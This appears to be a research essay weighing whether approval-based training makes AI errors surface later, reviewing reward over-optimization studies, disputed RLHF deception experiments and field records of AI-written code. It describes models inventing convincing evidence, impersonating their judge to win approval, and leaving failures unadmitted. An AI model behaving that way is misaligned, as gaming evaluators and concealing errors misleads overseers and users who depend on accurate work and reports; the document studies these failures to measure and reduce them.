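In the worked example of selective removal, 10 late-surfacing errors per 1,000 tasks remained after training. Suppose a new evaluator can catch 6 of them. The developer first uses it to check the model's work, then trains the model on its verdicts. As before, training removes nine tenths of the errors the evaluator catches and half of those it misses.

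| Per 1,000 tasks | Early-caught errors | Late-surfacing errors | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After training on the old evaluator | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| The new evaluator checks the same work | 14 | 4 | 22% |
| After training on the new evaluator | 1.4 | 2 | 59% |

The late rate falls at every step and ends at a tenth of its starting value, so the objection succeeds if the claim is about the rate. The late share drops with each new evaluator, then climbs back once the model has trained on it. Each better evaluator catches errors that the previous one missed, and training then removes the errors it can catch.

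If training on the new evaluator also converted 3 of the 14 caught errors into ones the evaluator misses, 5 late errors would remain instead of 2. That is still half as many as under the old evaluator, but more than the 4 there were before the second round of training. In that case, the developer would have done better to use the new evaluator only for checking.

Developers can also train the evaluator to improve along with the model. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with school mathematics in which one model learned to write correct solutions, another learned to write wrong but convincing ones, and a third learned to tell them apart. The first model's solutions became easier to check, though slightly less accurate, than those from a model trained only to be correct. In effect, the experimenters produced hidden errors and taught the evaluator to find them. They could do this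 because they knew the right answers, which nobody knows for tasks that are hard to supervise.

### Learning from late errors

Developers can turn late failures into tests and training data only after those failures surface. When an error takes months to surface, the AI model that made it will often have been replaced, though the lesson can still help the next model. A training set assembled today contains few of the slowest errors from recent models, because most of them haven't surfaced yet. The kinds of late error that only newer models make will be the last to be included.

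This is tolerable for the online shop because the shop survives its first failure. It loses some renewals in December, fixes the code, adds a test and never has that problem again.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on the safety of very powerful AI can't work this way. Researchers can't put such a system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from safer, indirect tests. Doing more research before release might not help, because ten papers that report little danger could all be wrong if they depend on the same false assumption about how AI systems behave.

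One proposed remedy is to break a judgement that people can't make reliably into smaller ones that they can. In *debate*, for instance, two models argue opposite sides until the disagreement comes down to a point that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of this kind are enough, because experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and answers that share assumptions will be hard to combine.

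Hubinger suggests that researchers practise by deliberately building models with a known flaw, then testing whether a training method removes it and whether their checks detect it. This lets them study the kind of error that is usually detected late, at a scale where missing it does no harm. How far the results apply to a more powerful system depends on how closely the planted flaw resembles those that arise on their own.

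## Objection: feedback training makes answers more accurate

Researchers who train a model on evaluators' verdicts can also test it on questions whose answers they know. If the training mainly taught the model to hide its errors, evaluators would approve more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In many experiments, accuracy rises, sometimes by a lot. Supporters of this objection conclude that answering correctly is usually the easiest way for a model to win approval.

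If feedback training makes answers more accurate, errors that surface late should become rarer, even though their share of all errors can still grow. This holds only if the remaining errors don't become so much harder to spot that more of them get past review in total.

### The early record

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, provided some of the first evidence for this objection. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

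However, OpenAI had first trained the model to imitate answers written by people, and the version with only this training made things up even less often than the final one. RLHF therefore doesn't explain the fall in invented facts.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after RLHF on a range of exams. The model's average score hardly changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, but its calibration got much worse. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Poor calibration makes errors harder to find, because a reviewer who is short of time can rely less on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check first.

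Both models are long obsolete, and factual accuracy was only one of several aims of their training. Researchers have since trained models with accuracy as the main aim.

### Training for factual accuracy

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic fact-checker as the evaluator. The checker splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence, and uses a language model to decide whether the evidence supports each claim. After a small Llama 3.1 model was trained this way, the share of its claims that the checker could support rose from 45.0% to 68.1% on six sets of open-ended questions. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0, so the model wasn't just saying less.

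When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the share and number of supported claims, the share reached 74.5%, but a separate AI judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The model had learned to pad its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance removed most of the padding.

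Omissions are harder to see than padding. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that factuality measures of this kind score what a model says, not what a full answer should contain. A reader who doesn't know the subject may discover much later that an accurate answer left out the most important fact.

The test also used a fact-checker closely related to the one that supplied the training reward, which was a modified version of it. If the model had learned to write false claims that the checker accepts, the test would count them as supported. The researchers reduced this risk by using different language models in the two versions, but nobody checked the answers by hand, which would have cost about $4 per answer.

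*KuaFu* (2026) comes closer to ruling this out. It describes a system that answers questions about long records of a user's behaviour, which the system sees only in compressed form. During training, a reward model compared the system's answers with the full record. A stronger, independent model then scored 1,000 answers, and human evaluators found the same trends.

| KuaFu's answers | Before this training | After |
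|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 56.0% | 90.0% |
| Contain something invented | 33.5% | 4.5% |

Missed or incomplete answers became slightly more common, but answers with some fault fell from 44 in 100 to 10. More faulty answers would get past a reviewer than before only if the fraction the reviewer overlooks grew more than fourfold, which is impossible if the reviewer was already overlooking a quarter of them.

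The gains don't always extend to things the evaluator didn't check. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Chen and colleagues found that these models had rates of unsupported claims 10 and 13 percentage points higher than those of comparable models without that training. They suspect this is because the training rewarded mathematics and coding and mostly ignored factual accuracy.

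### A disputed experiment

The best-known evidence against the objection is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which approval rose and correctness barely changed. Besides the programming task, it included a reading task in which the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

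The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
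| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly, for example with made-up statistics. Its arguments were also more consistent, while the untrained model sometimes set out to defend one answer and ended up defending the other.

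In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they ran its code for the reading task, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Looking for the cause, they found two problems:

- The reward models never saw the story, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was correct.
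- The model in training saw only the first few hundred words of the story. According to GPT-4o, which compared the full and shortened versions, between 86% and 89% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it anyway, so training could reward little except how persuasive the argument sounded.

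Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. To do this, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and added a system to the prompts for marking which quotations really came from the story. This time, accuracy rose to about 70% as the reward increased.

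They give two figures for the model's starting accuracy. Accuracy rises from 36% to 70% on their training curve, and from 49% to 72% in their comparison with the original experiment. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the 36% is probably that low because the model failed to finish some answers or put them in the right format. The rise from 49% to 72% is the fairer measure of what the model learned about the questions.

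In another run, they shortened the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline must therefore have depended partly on the older model or prompts, but they didn't test which.

The rerun had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing to people. It also covered just one of the three settings in the table. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model. They did find that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened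 in deployed systems that learned from users' ratings.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They said that they hid the story to imitate a person who has no time to check a long article, and that they never told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception. They added that common training software shortens long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on the full ones. They still consider the deception unintended, but acknowledge that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

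The reply justifies withholding the story from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the model in training. Reviewers often approve work without reading the material behind it, and an appendix to the original paper does not list the story among the task-specific reward model's inputs. But a reviewer's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model in training. Few developers would do that on purpose, so the reading result is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

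The original experiment is still informative about tasks where a model can't find the right answer and the evaluator can't recognize it. Some real tasks are like that, including many that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. The human evaluators in the experiment did have the passage, but they accepted more of the model's wrong answers after its training, and the rerun doesn't contradict that result.

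Another test by Wen and colleagues also suggests that the flawed reward was to blame. They trained the model on whether its answers were correct and had people judge its answers to a sample of 160 questions. The model was correct more often, and the fraction of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On the programming task, the evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether their judgments were right.

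### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The results of both experiments could be correct for the conditions they tested, and over-optimization helps explain how. The standard measurements of over-optimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained language models to score well with the smaller ones. At each point in that training, they could check how the gold model scored the answers.

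The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score used in training kept going up. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from where it started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the probabilities the model gives to possible answers before and after training. The constant α sets how much training helps at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. The starting model's average score is set to zero.

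To find the peak, set the slope of this curve to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose α is 3 and β is 1. The gold score then peaks at about 7.4, when d = e², which is also about 7.4. With a worse reward model, β might be 1.5, and the gold score would peak at about 4.1, when d = e, or about 2.7. If a developer using this worse model kept training until d reached 7.4, the best stopping point with the first model, the gold score would fall back to zero.

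This fits what Gao and colleagues found when they varied the size of the reward model. They could keep α the same for all sizes, while β changed smoothly. Larger reward models and more preference data both gave better gold scores. A larger language model didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, which is some evidence against the worry that more capable models will exploit an evaluator's faults sooner.

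Simple random noise in the ratings wouldn't produce such a decline. If each rating is true quality plus random noise, and noise makes up half of the variation in ratings, then choosing answers rated 10 points higher still improves true quality by about 5 points on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause, such as noise that doesn't fit this simple model or faults that training can exploit.

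The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, and the gold score is another model's rating rather than a measure of correctness. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Collecting more preferences raises the ceiling only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain and confirmed its shape in experiments with a much larger gold model. Up to a constant, the gain grows as

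√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the KL divergence, or d². Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the most that training can achieve by about 41%. Beyond the point where K matches log M, further training risks exploiting the reward model instead of improving the answers. Collecting fresh ratings and retraining the reward model also helps, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the gains shrink with each round.

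In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this rise and fall in accuracy on problems with known correct answers. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure progress. Accuracy on new problems rose from a little under 67% to a peak of 72.6%, then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising.

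By then the model had found ways to win approval without solving the problem. It wrote comments as though it were the judge in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A developer would report that training on approval makes answers more accurate if they stopped at the peak, but less accurate if they continued. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and developers rely on judges mostly where they don't have one. When Kenton and colleagues added a second player that criticizes each solution before the judge decides, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer before declining.

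Another of their tests supports the objection more directly. They told the model to give wrong answers, but trained it as before to win the judge's approval. It soon ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The researchers attribute this to solving the problem being an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

However, what the model learned about the judge carried over to new problems more easily than what it learned about mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems, the loss on new problems was greater for a model rewarded for correct answers than for one rewarded by the judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all sorts of questions, while each mathematical skill helps with only some of them.

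### What accuracy leaves out

We can't infer from rising accuracy what is happening to the errors that remain. In the mathematics experiment, the judge's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones declined steadily during training, even though accuracy improved for part of it. The researchers measured this ability with a correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

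The number of wrong answers that reviewers accept can fall even if reviewers become easier to fool. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, wrong answers fell from 51 in 100 to 28. If human reviewers had still become as easy to fool as in the original experiment with that reward model, accepting 70.2% of wrong answers instead of 46.7%, the accepted wrong answers would have fallen from about 24 in 100 answers to about 20. The objection would then hold for the number of hidden errors, although their share of all errors would have risen by half.

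The remaining errors might be harder to see partly because of the answers' tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (ICLR 2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness. People reported fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers than were really there. The paper also presents preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. Raters influenced by assertiveness reward a confident tone as well as accuracy, and the model can learn both.

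Later experiments support the same conclusion. The mathematics model used more authoritative language as it learned to fool its judge. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators endorsed more wrong answers with complete confidence after training. On the programming task, the increase was mostly in errors that evaluators accepted with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

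A model can also make its errors easier to see by admitting them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects such admissions. In their main task, a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a model that had already learned to report when its attempt failed, then trained it with a reward that depended only on success. They repeated this training 20 times with different random choices, such as the order of the problems.

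The 20 trained models solved similar fractions of the problems, between 34% and 49%, but the fraction of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. If two of these models each solved 42 problems out of 100, one that admitted 90% of its 58 failures would leave about 6 unadmitted, while one that admitted 26% would leave about 43.

On average, the trained models admitted 63% of their failures, compared with 68% before training, and half of them admitted more than the starting model did, so these results aren't evidence that training steadily teaches models to conceal failure. The behaviour drifted because the reward didn't depend on it. A harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", drifted in the same way, with its frequency ranging from 0% to 90% across training runs. When the researchers tied the phrase to a clear rule, the models from nearly every run followed the rule perfectly.

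A reward can also discourage honesty by accident. This kind of training compares several attempts at a problem and makes everything in the worse ones less likely, including any admission of failure. In a small trial with three pairs of runs, Feng and colleagues exempted admissions from this penalty, and the admission rate rose by 19 percentage points on average. Larger trials didn't show that the exemption made runs more alike, so the penalty affects admissions but doesn't explain why their rate varies so much between runs.

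Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts worked better. It cut the variation in admissions by about half, though the model solved somewhat fewer problems. In a larger model, it also reduced false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%. The results show that a developer could repeat a training run, get the same accuracy, and end up with a model whose failures are much harder to notice. Smaller tests with Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi models didn't find such large differences, so the problem isn't universal. The tasks were artificial, so the results don't indicate how often deployed models fail to admit errors.

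### Ratings given after the consequences are known

The experiments so far compare accuracy with approval, but the claim is also about when errors are detected. If models learn to hide errors because people rate answers too early, training on later ratings should produce a model that hides fewer of them.

Liang and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025). They trained models to advise people in simulations of shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing online courses. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rates the advice at the end of the conversation. A shopper who has just heard that a television has the feature they wanted will probably be pleased, whether or not the television has it. In the alternative, the evaluator rates the advice after seeing a simulation of what happens next, including the shopper's discovery that the feature is missing.

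Ordinary RLHF made the models more pleasing but could leave users worse off. Training on the later ratings served users considerably better, and a study with human participants had the same result. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when the model itself predicts them, because the evaluator no longer relies on expectations that the advice has shaped.

This comparison comes closer to testing the claim than a comparison of accuracy scores does, because the two methods differ mainly in what the evaluator knows when giving the rating. It supports the idea that early ratings can teach a model to create problems that surface later, but it also shows that a model can learn from people's approval without this effect.

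The remedy depends on simulating the consequences that expose the error. Someone who rated the billing function after watching a simulated year of renewals would see it fail in December and reject it. If the simulation covered only October and November, they would approve it, as the September reviewer did.

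## What records of AI-written code in use show

Software development leaves a more complete record than most other kinds of work, so researchers can often look up the consequences of a change instead of simulating them. Most projects use version control, which stores every change, including repairs, with its date, its author and the exact lines involved. The history therefore shows when someone wrote a faulty line and when someone corrected it.

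Most of the studies use public projects on GitHub, where a contributor proposes a change as a *pull request* and *merging* the request makes the change part of the project. Errors found after the merge count as late, although the review before it is often slight. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier work in which 61.4% of AI agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Some errors therefore count as late even though a reviewer could have spotted them at a glance.

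### Tracing a fault to the change that caused it

The standard tracing method is an algorithm called SZZ. It searches for changes whose descriptions contain words such as "fix" or "bug". For each one, it finds the earlier change that last touched the altered lines and treats that earlier change as the cause. For example, when the shop's engineers repair the billing function in December, they replace the line that adds one to the month, and the history shows that the AI tool wrote that line in September.

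This can easily go wrong. If someone had only re-indented the line in October, SZZ could flag the re-indenting as the cause. If the repair only adds a new line, there is no old line to trace. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) uses a common version of SZZ and cites a test of its accuracy. In that test, only 39% of the changes SZZ flagged had caused a fault, and it found 67% of the changes that had.

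That many mistakes can make a large difference look small. Suppose people's changes caused 100 faults and the same number of agents' changes caused 50. At those accuracy levels, SZZ would correctly blame 67 of the people's changes and wrongly blame about 105 others. If it also wrongly blamed 105 of the agents' changes, the totals would be about 172 and 138, so a true ratio of two to one would look like about 1.2 to one.

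### Right-censoring and survival curves

Right-censoring distorts any comparison between older and newer code. Suppose each batch of code contains 12 hidden errors, and one of them surfaces at the end of each month for a year. At the end of December, the record looks like this:

| Batch written at the start of | Errors surfaced so far | Mean latency of those errors |
|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 6.5 months |
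| July | 6 | 3.5 months |
| October | 3 | 2 months |

October's code appears to have a quarter as many errors as January's, and its errors appear to surface in less than a third of the time, even though the two batches are equally faulty. Since most AI-written code is recent, it will look better than it is when compared with a project's older human code.

One remedy is to track every change for the same length of time and exclude any too recent to be tracked that long. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did this with a 30-day window, which excluded 67 of their 130 pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

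The other remedy is a *survival curve*, which uses each line of code for as long as anyone has observed it. The usual estimate of the fraction of lines still unchanged at time t is

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of lines changed at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still unchanged and under observation just before. Suppose a project has 100 new lines and developers change 10 of them in the first month. Another 40 are only a month old, so their record stops there. Developers then change 5 of the remaining 50 in the second month. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.9, so 81% of lines last two months. Simply counting the 85 unchanged lines would give 85%, which is too high because 40 of those lines haven't been through a second month.

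The curve rests on the assumption that lines with short records would have fared like the others, and it ends where the longest record ends. It also does not distinguish lines with undiscovered faults from sound ones.

### How long AI-written code lasts

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined whether AI agents' code is disposable, meaning that developers merge it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. Their sample was 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects, some by people and some by AI agents. They tracked each line until someone changed it or until the end of 2025, which gave every line at least five months.

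In these projects, developers were about 17% less likely at any given time to change a still-untouched agent line than a human line in the same project. This estimate counts every pull request equally and comes from a *hazard ratio* of 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93. When every line counted equally, a few enormous pull requests dominated the result. The ratio was then 0.91, and the interval of 0.69 to 1.20 was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

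The ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards, so the gap appeared only with time. Sound code would produce this pattern, as would code whose faults take longer to notice or code in places that developers seldom revisit. For example, lines in test files tend to last longer, and the agents other than Devin put 35.6% of their lines there, compared with 24.1% for people. Adjusting for the history of each file removed about a quarter of the overall difference.

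Rahman and colleagues considered whether agent code lasts longer only because its faults surface later. If so, they reasoned, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes developers make to agent code than of those they make to human code. The shares were 35.6% and 32.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the researchers see no sign of later faults within their observation period.

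This test can detect only faults that surface before the observation period ends. Faults that stay hidden lead to no fixes, so code with many of them would show fewer bug fixes. The researchers also sorted changes by keywords in their descriptions without checking the results by hand, and they warn against reading the resulting shares as defect rates.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, reached a less favourable result. They followed code merged in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and recorded the reason for each later change. Developers changed agent-written and human-written code at similar rates overall, but changed agent-written code to fix bugs at a 45% higher rate. Within a project, months with a larger share of agent-written code were followed by months with more corrective work, including work by people.

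They also found that each additional 10 percentage points of changes merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of a project's agent code. This could be because nobody looked for the errors, in which case the remedy is to review more code, however the models were trained. It could also be because projects that skip review are careless in other ways.

The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different agents. Rahman and colleagues started from a collection of pull requests, and only 31 of those they followed came from Claude Code. Xia and Miller looked for agents' names and signatures on individual changes. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports that these approaches find almost entirely different agents. OpenAI's Codex has by far the most pull requests but leaves almost no signatures, while Claude Code is nearly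 the reverse. Two studies of "AI-written code" can therefore cover mostly different companies' products.

### Fixes and reverts

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for repairs directly. For each merged pull request, they collected later fixes to the same files and checked whether each one corrected a problem the pull request had introduced. Two people labelled a sample, and a language model judged the rest. When people rechecked 60 of the fixes the model had accepted, they agreed with the model on 54.

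Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Checking the fixes greatly lowered the count. In the full set of agent pull requests, 22.9% had a later fix to one of the same files, but only 4.5% had a verified one.

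This is the clearest sign that agents' code contains more errors that get past review, but it concerns errors that are found soon. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. A 30-day window would miss the billing fault and most of the defects in the Foresight-SWE benchmark. A higher rate of early fixes can also mean that someone is finding errors sooner. The agent that wrote the code also supplied the fix in 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, so some may have been made because a developer still using the agent on the same feature noticed the problem.

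*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted *reverts*, in which developers undo a change altogether, within a 90-day window. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. The other three agents were close to the human rate.

These figures are indirect evidence. Kraishan searched later changes to each pull request's most-changed file for descriptions that mention a revert, so some of those reverts may have undone somebody else's work. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests came from projects outside the human sample. Developers also choose which agent gets which task. If they give Codex simple jobs and Devin ambitious ones, the rates would differ even if both agents were equally reliable.

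Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from Python projects. They divided the time each project had been using agents into four equal periods and matched the numbers of agent and human pull requests within each. In all four periods, agents' pull requests were less likely to contain a change that SZZ identified as the source of a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was very small.

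The rate for agents also fell between the second and third quarters. The researchers suggest that teams had learned to use agents better or that the agents had improved. But they stopped collecting data in November 2025, so bugs from later quarters had less time to surface. They describe no adjustment for this, and the shorter follow-up alone could produce such a fall. The comparison with people is more reliable because both groups come from the same projects and quarters.

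Khosravani and Mockus's census of more than 180 million code repositories gives the most favourable result for AI. They took bug fixes made by people and checked whether an AI agent had made the previous change to the same file. If an agent's changes needed human fixes as often as everyone else's, the share of fixes that follow its changes should equal its share of all changes. The actual share was 0.33 times the expected share for Claude Code, 0.38 times for OpenHands and 0.56 times for Aider.

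However, counting only fixes made by people can understate errors in agents' code, because agents often repair their own work. In the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, people made 27% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89% of the fixes to people's changes. If agents and people made errors at the same rate, human fixes would follow AI changes only about 0.3 times as often as expected (27/89), which is close to the figure for Claude Code. The two studies cover different agents, so the match may be a coincidence, but a ratio this low can occur even if the AI's code is no cleaner.

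Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against line-by-line tracing and found 99% agreement on whether an AI or a person had made the earlier change. This is limited evidence of the shortcut's accuracy, because the tracing attributed only 1.1% of the cases to AI. A method that always attributed the change to a person would also have agreed about 99% of the time.

They call this result their weakest evidence on code quality, because between 15% and 46% of the later changes are missing from their data. They think the most likely explanation for their overall results is that developers give agents different work. About 55% of Claude Code's changes had descriptions that mentioned fixing something, compared with 42% of people's changes in the same projects. A small repair to old code may be less likely to introduce a new fault than a new feature is.

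### Issues that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used a method that doesn't depend on anyone having fixed a bug. They ran static-analysis tools on code just before and just after each of 302,600 AI-written changes and found 484,366 new issues. Of the issues the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to remain (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). This may mean that developers remove most issues early or not at all, but the age groups also come from different periods and projects. The study counts an issue as gone if someone deleted the whole file, even if nobody had noticed the issue.

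Developers may already know about the issues that remain and not care, since common tools can detect all of these issues. *Code smells*, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it, account for 89.3% of them. Liu and colleagues included no human baseline because they doubted that they could reliably identify code written without AI, so we can't tell whether 22.7% is high. A baseline might not have helped much, because in the C++ study similar warnings didn't separate AI code from human code, while tests on running programs did.

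The individual cases show more about how long errors go undetected. In Intel's librealsense project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and a maintainer fixed it three weeks later. In the firecrawl project, Devin used a variable that didn't exist, and the fix came 42 days later. Both errors resemble the misspelled variable that crashes the first time a reviewer runs the code. They probably lasted for weeks because nobody ran those lines, so an error doesn't have to be subtle to surface late.

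### Which readings the records test

The records weaken a strong version of the rate reading, in which AI-written code is full of hidden faults that surface within a few months. Estimates range from about half the human rate of reverts, for Codex, to 1.6 times the human odds of an early fix. If agents' code contained ten times as many such faults as human code, nearly all of these studies would have found a large excess, even with crude tracing. The records can't rule out a moderate excess, and two of the more careful studies found one.

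These records provide much less evidence about errors that take a long time to detect. The 30-day and 90-day windows are far shorter than the median latency of Linux kernel bugs. Even the longest of these studies of agents' code tracks only the oldest code for as long as a little over a year.

Testing whether a larger share of agents' errors is found late requires a count of the errors that reviewers caught before the merge, which none of the studies provides. Suppose 37 of 1,000 agent pull requests and 23 of 1,000 human ones need a fix after merging, roughly the rates that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, and each has one error. If reviewers had caught 150 errors in the agents' work and 60 in the people's, the agents would have more late errors per pull request, but late errors would make up a smaller share of their total (20%, against 28% for people). If reviewers had caught 60 errors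 in each group's work, the agents' late share would also be higher, at 38%.

The records also don't settle the claim if it is read as a claim about harm. They count a fix to a typing mistake the same as a fix to a data leak, and total harm also depends on how many AI-written changes there are. In the projects where Khosravani and Mockus found AI-written changes, AI's share of all changes rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Growth that large can affect total harm more than any difference per change that these studies found.

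Every study compares AI with people, so none isolates the effect of approval training, which is what the claim is about. Suppose a model leaves 60 late-surfacing errors per 1,000 changes before this training and 37 after it, while people leave 23. The training has cut these errors by more than a third, but a field study would show only that AI is worse than people. If the training had instead doubled the model's late errors from 10 to 20, the study would show that AI is slightly better than people.

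## What data would settle the question

An experiment lets researchers vary how much approval training a model receives, which they can't do with field records. It can settle the question if the claim and the objections to it predict different results.

The table gives their predictions for a model as evaluator optimization increases and task difficulty stays the same. The predictions for the objections about capability and evaluators also assume that models or reviewers improve at the same time. Predictions that another row contradicts are in bold.

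| Position | Early rate | Late rate | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, through selective removal | Falls | **Falls more slowly or stays level** | **Rises** |
| Claim, through conversion | Falls | **Rises** | **Rises** |
| Objection: capability | Falls | **Falls about as fast** | **Does not rise** |
| Objection: shared causes | Falls | **Falls about as fast** | **Does not rise** |
| Objection: better evaluators | Falls overall | **Falls** | **Does not rise** |
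| Objection: greater accuracy | Falls | **Falls** | Can still rise |

All sides expect fewer early-caught errors, so counting those would not settle the question. Conversion is the only explanation in the table that would raise the rate of late-caught errors, so that rate is the test for it. The share of errors caught late tests the objections about capability, shared causes and evaluators. Selective removal and the accuracy objection can both be true, so the data need not distinguish between them.

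### The experiment

1. Take one model that already follows instructions and make copies. Leave one untrained. Train the others on an evaluator's verdicts for different lengths of time, some with a weak evaluator and some with a strong one. Train a further set on the correct answers.
2. Give every copy the same tasks, none of which appeared in training.
3. Have ordinary reviewers accept or reject each output in the usual time, without knowing which copy produced it.
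4. Audit every output, accepted or rejected, by a much deeper method.

The audit could use an answer key, a large set of hidden tests, or experts with no time limit. On Wen and colleagues' programming task, reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the audit ran about 34 tests that people had designed without a deadline.

If an output is wrong according to the audit, the error counts as early-caught if the reviewer rejected the output and late-surfacing if the reviewer accepted it. The rejected outputs need auditing too, because reviewers also reject good work. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a strong model check a weaker one's answers to hard mathematics problems. The strong model rejected 46% of the answers, although only 39% were wrong.

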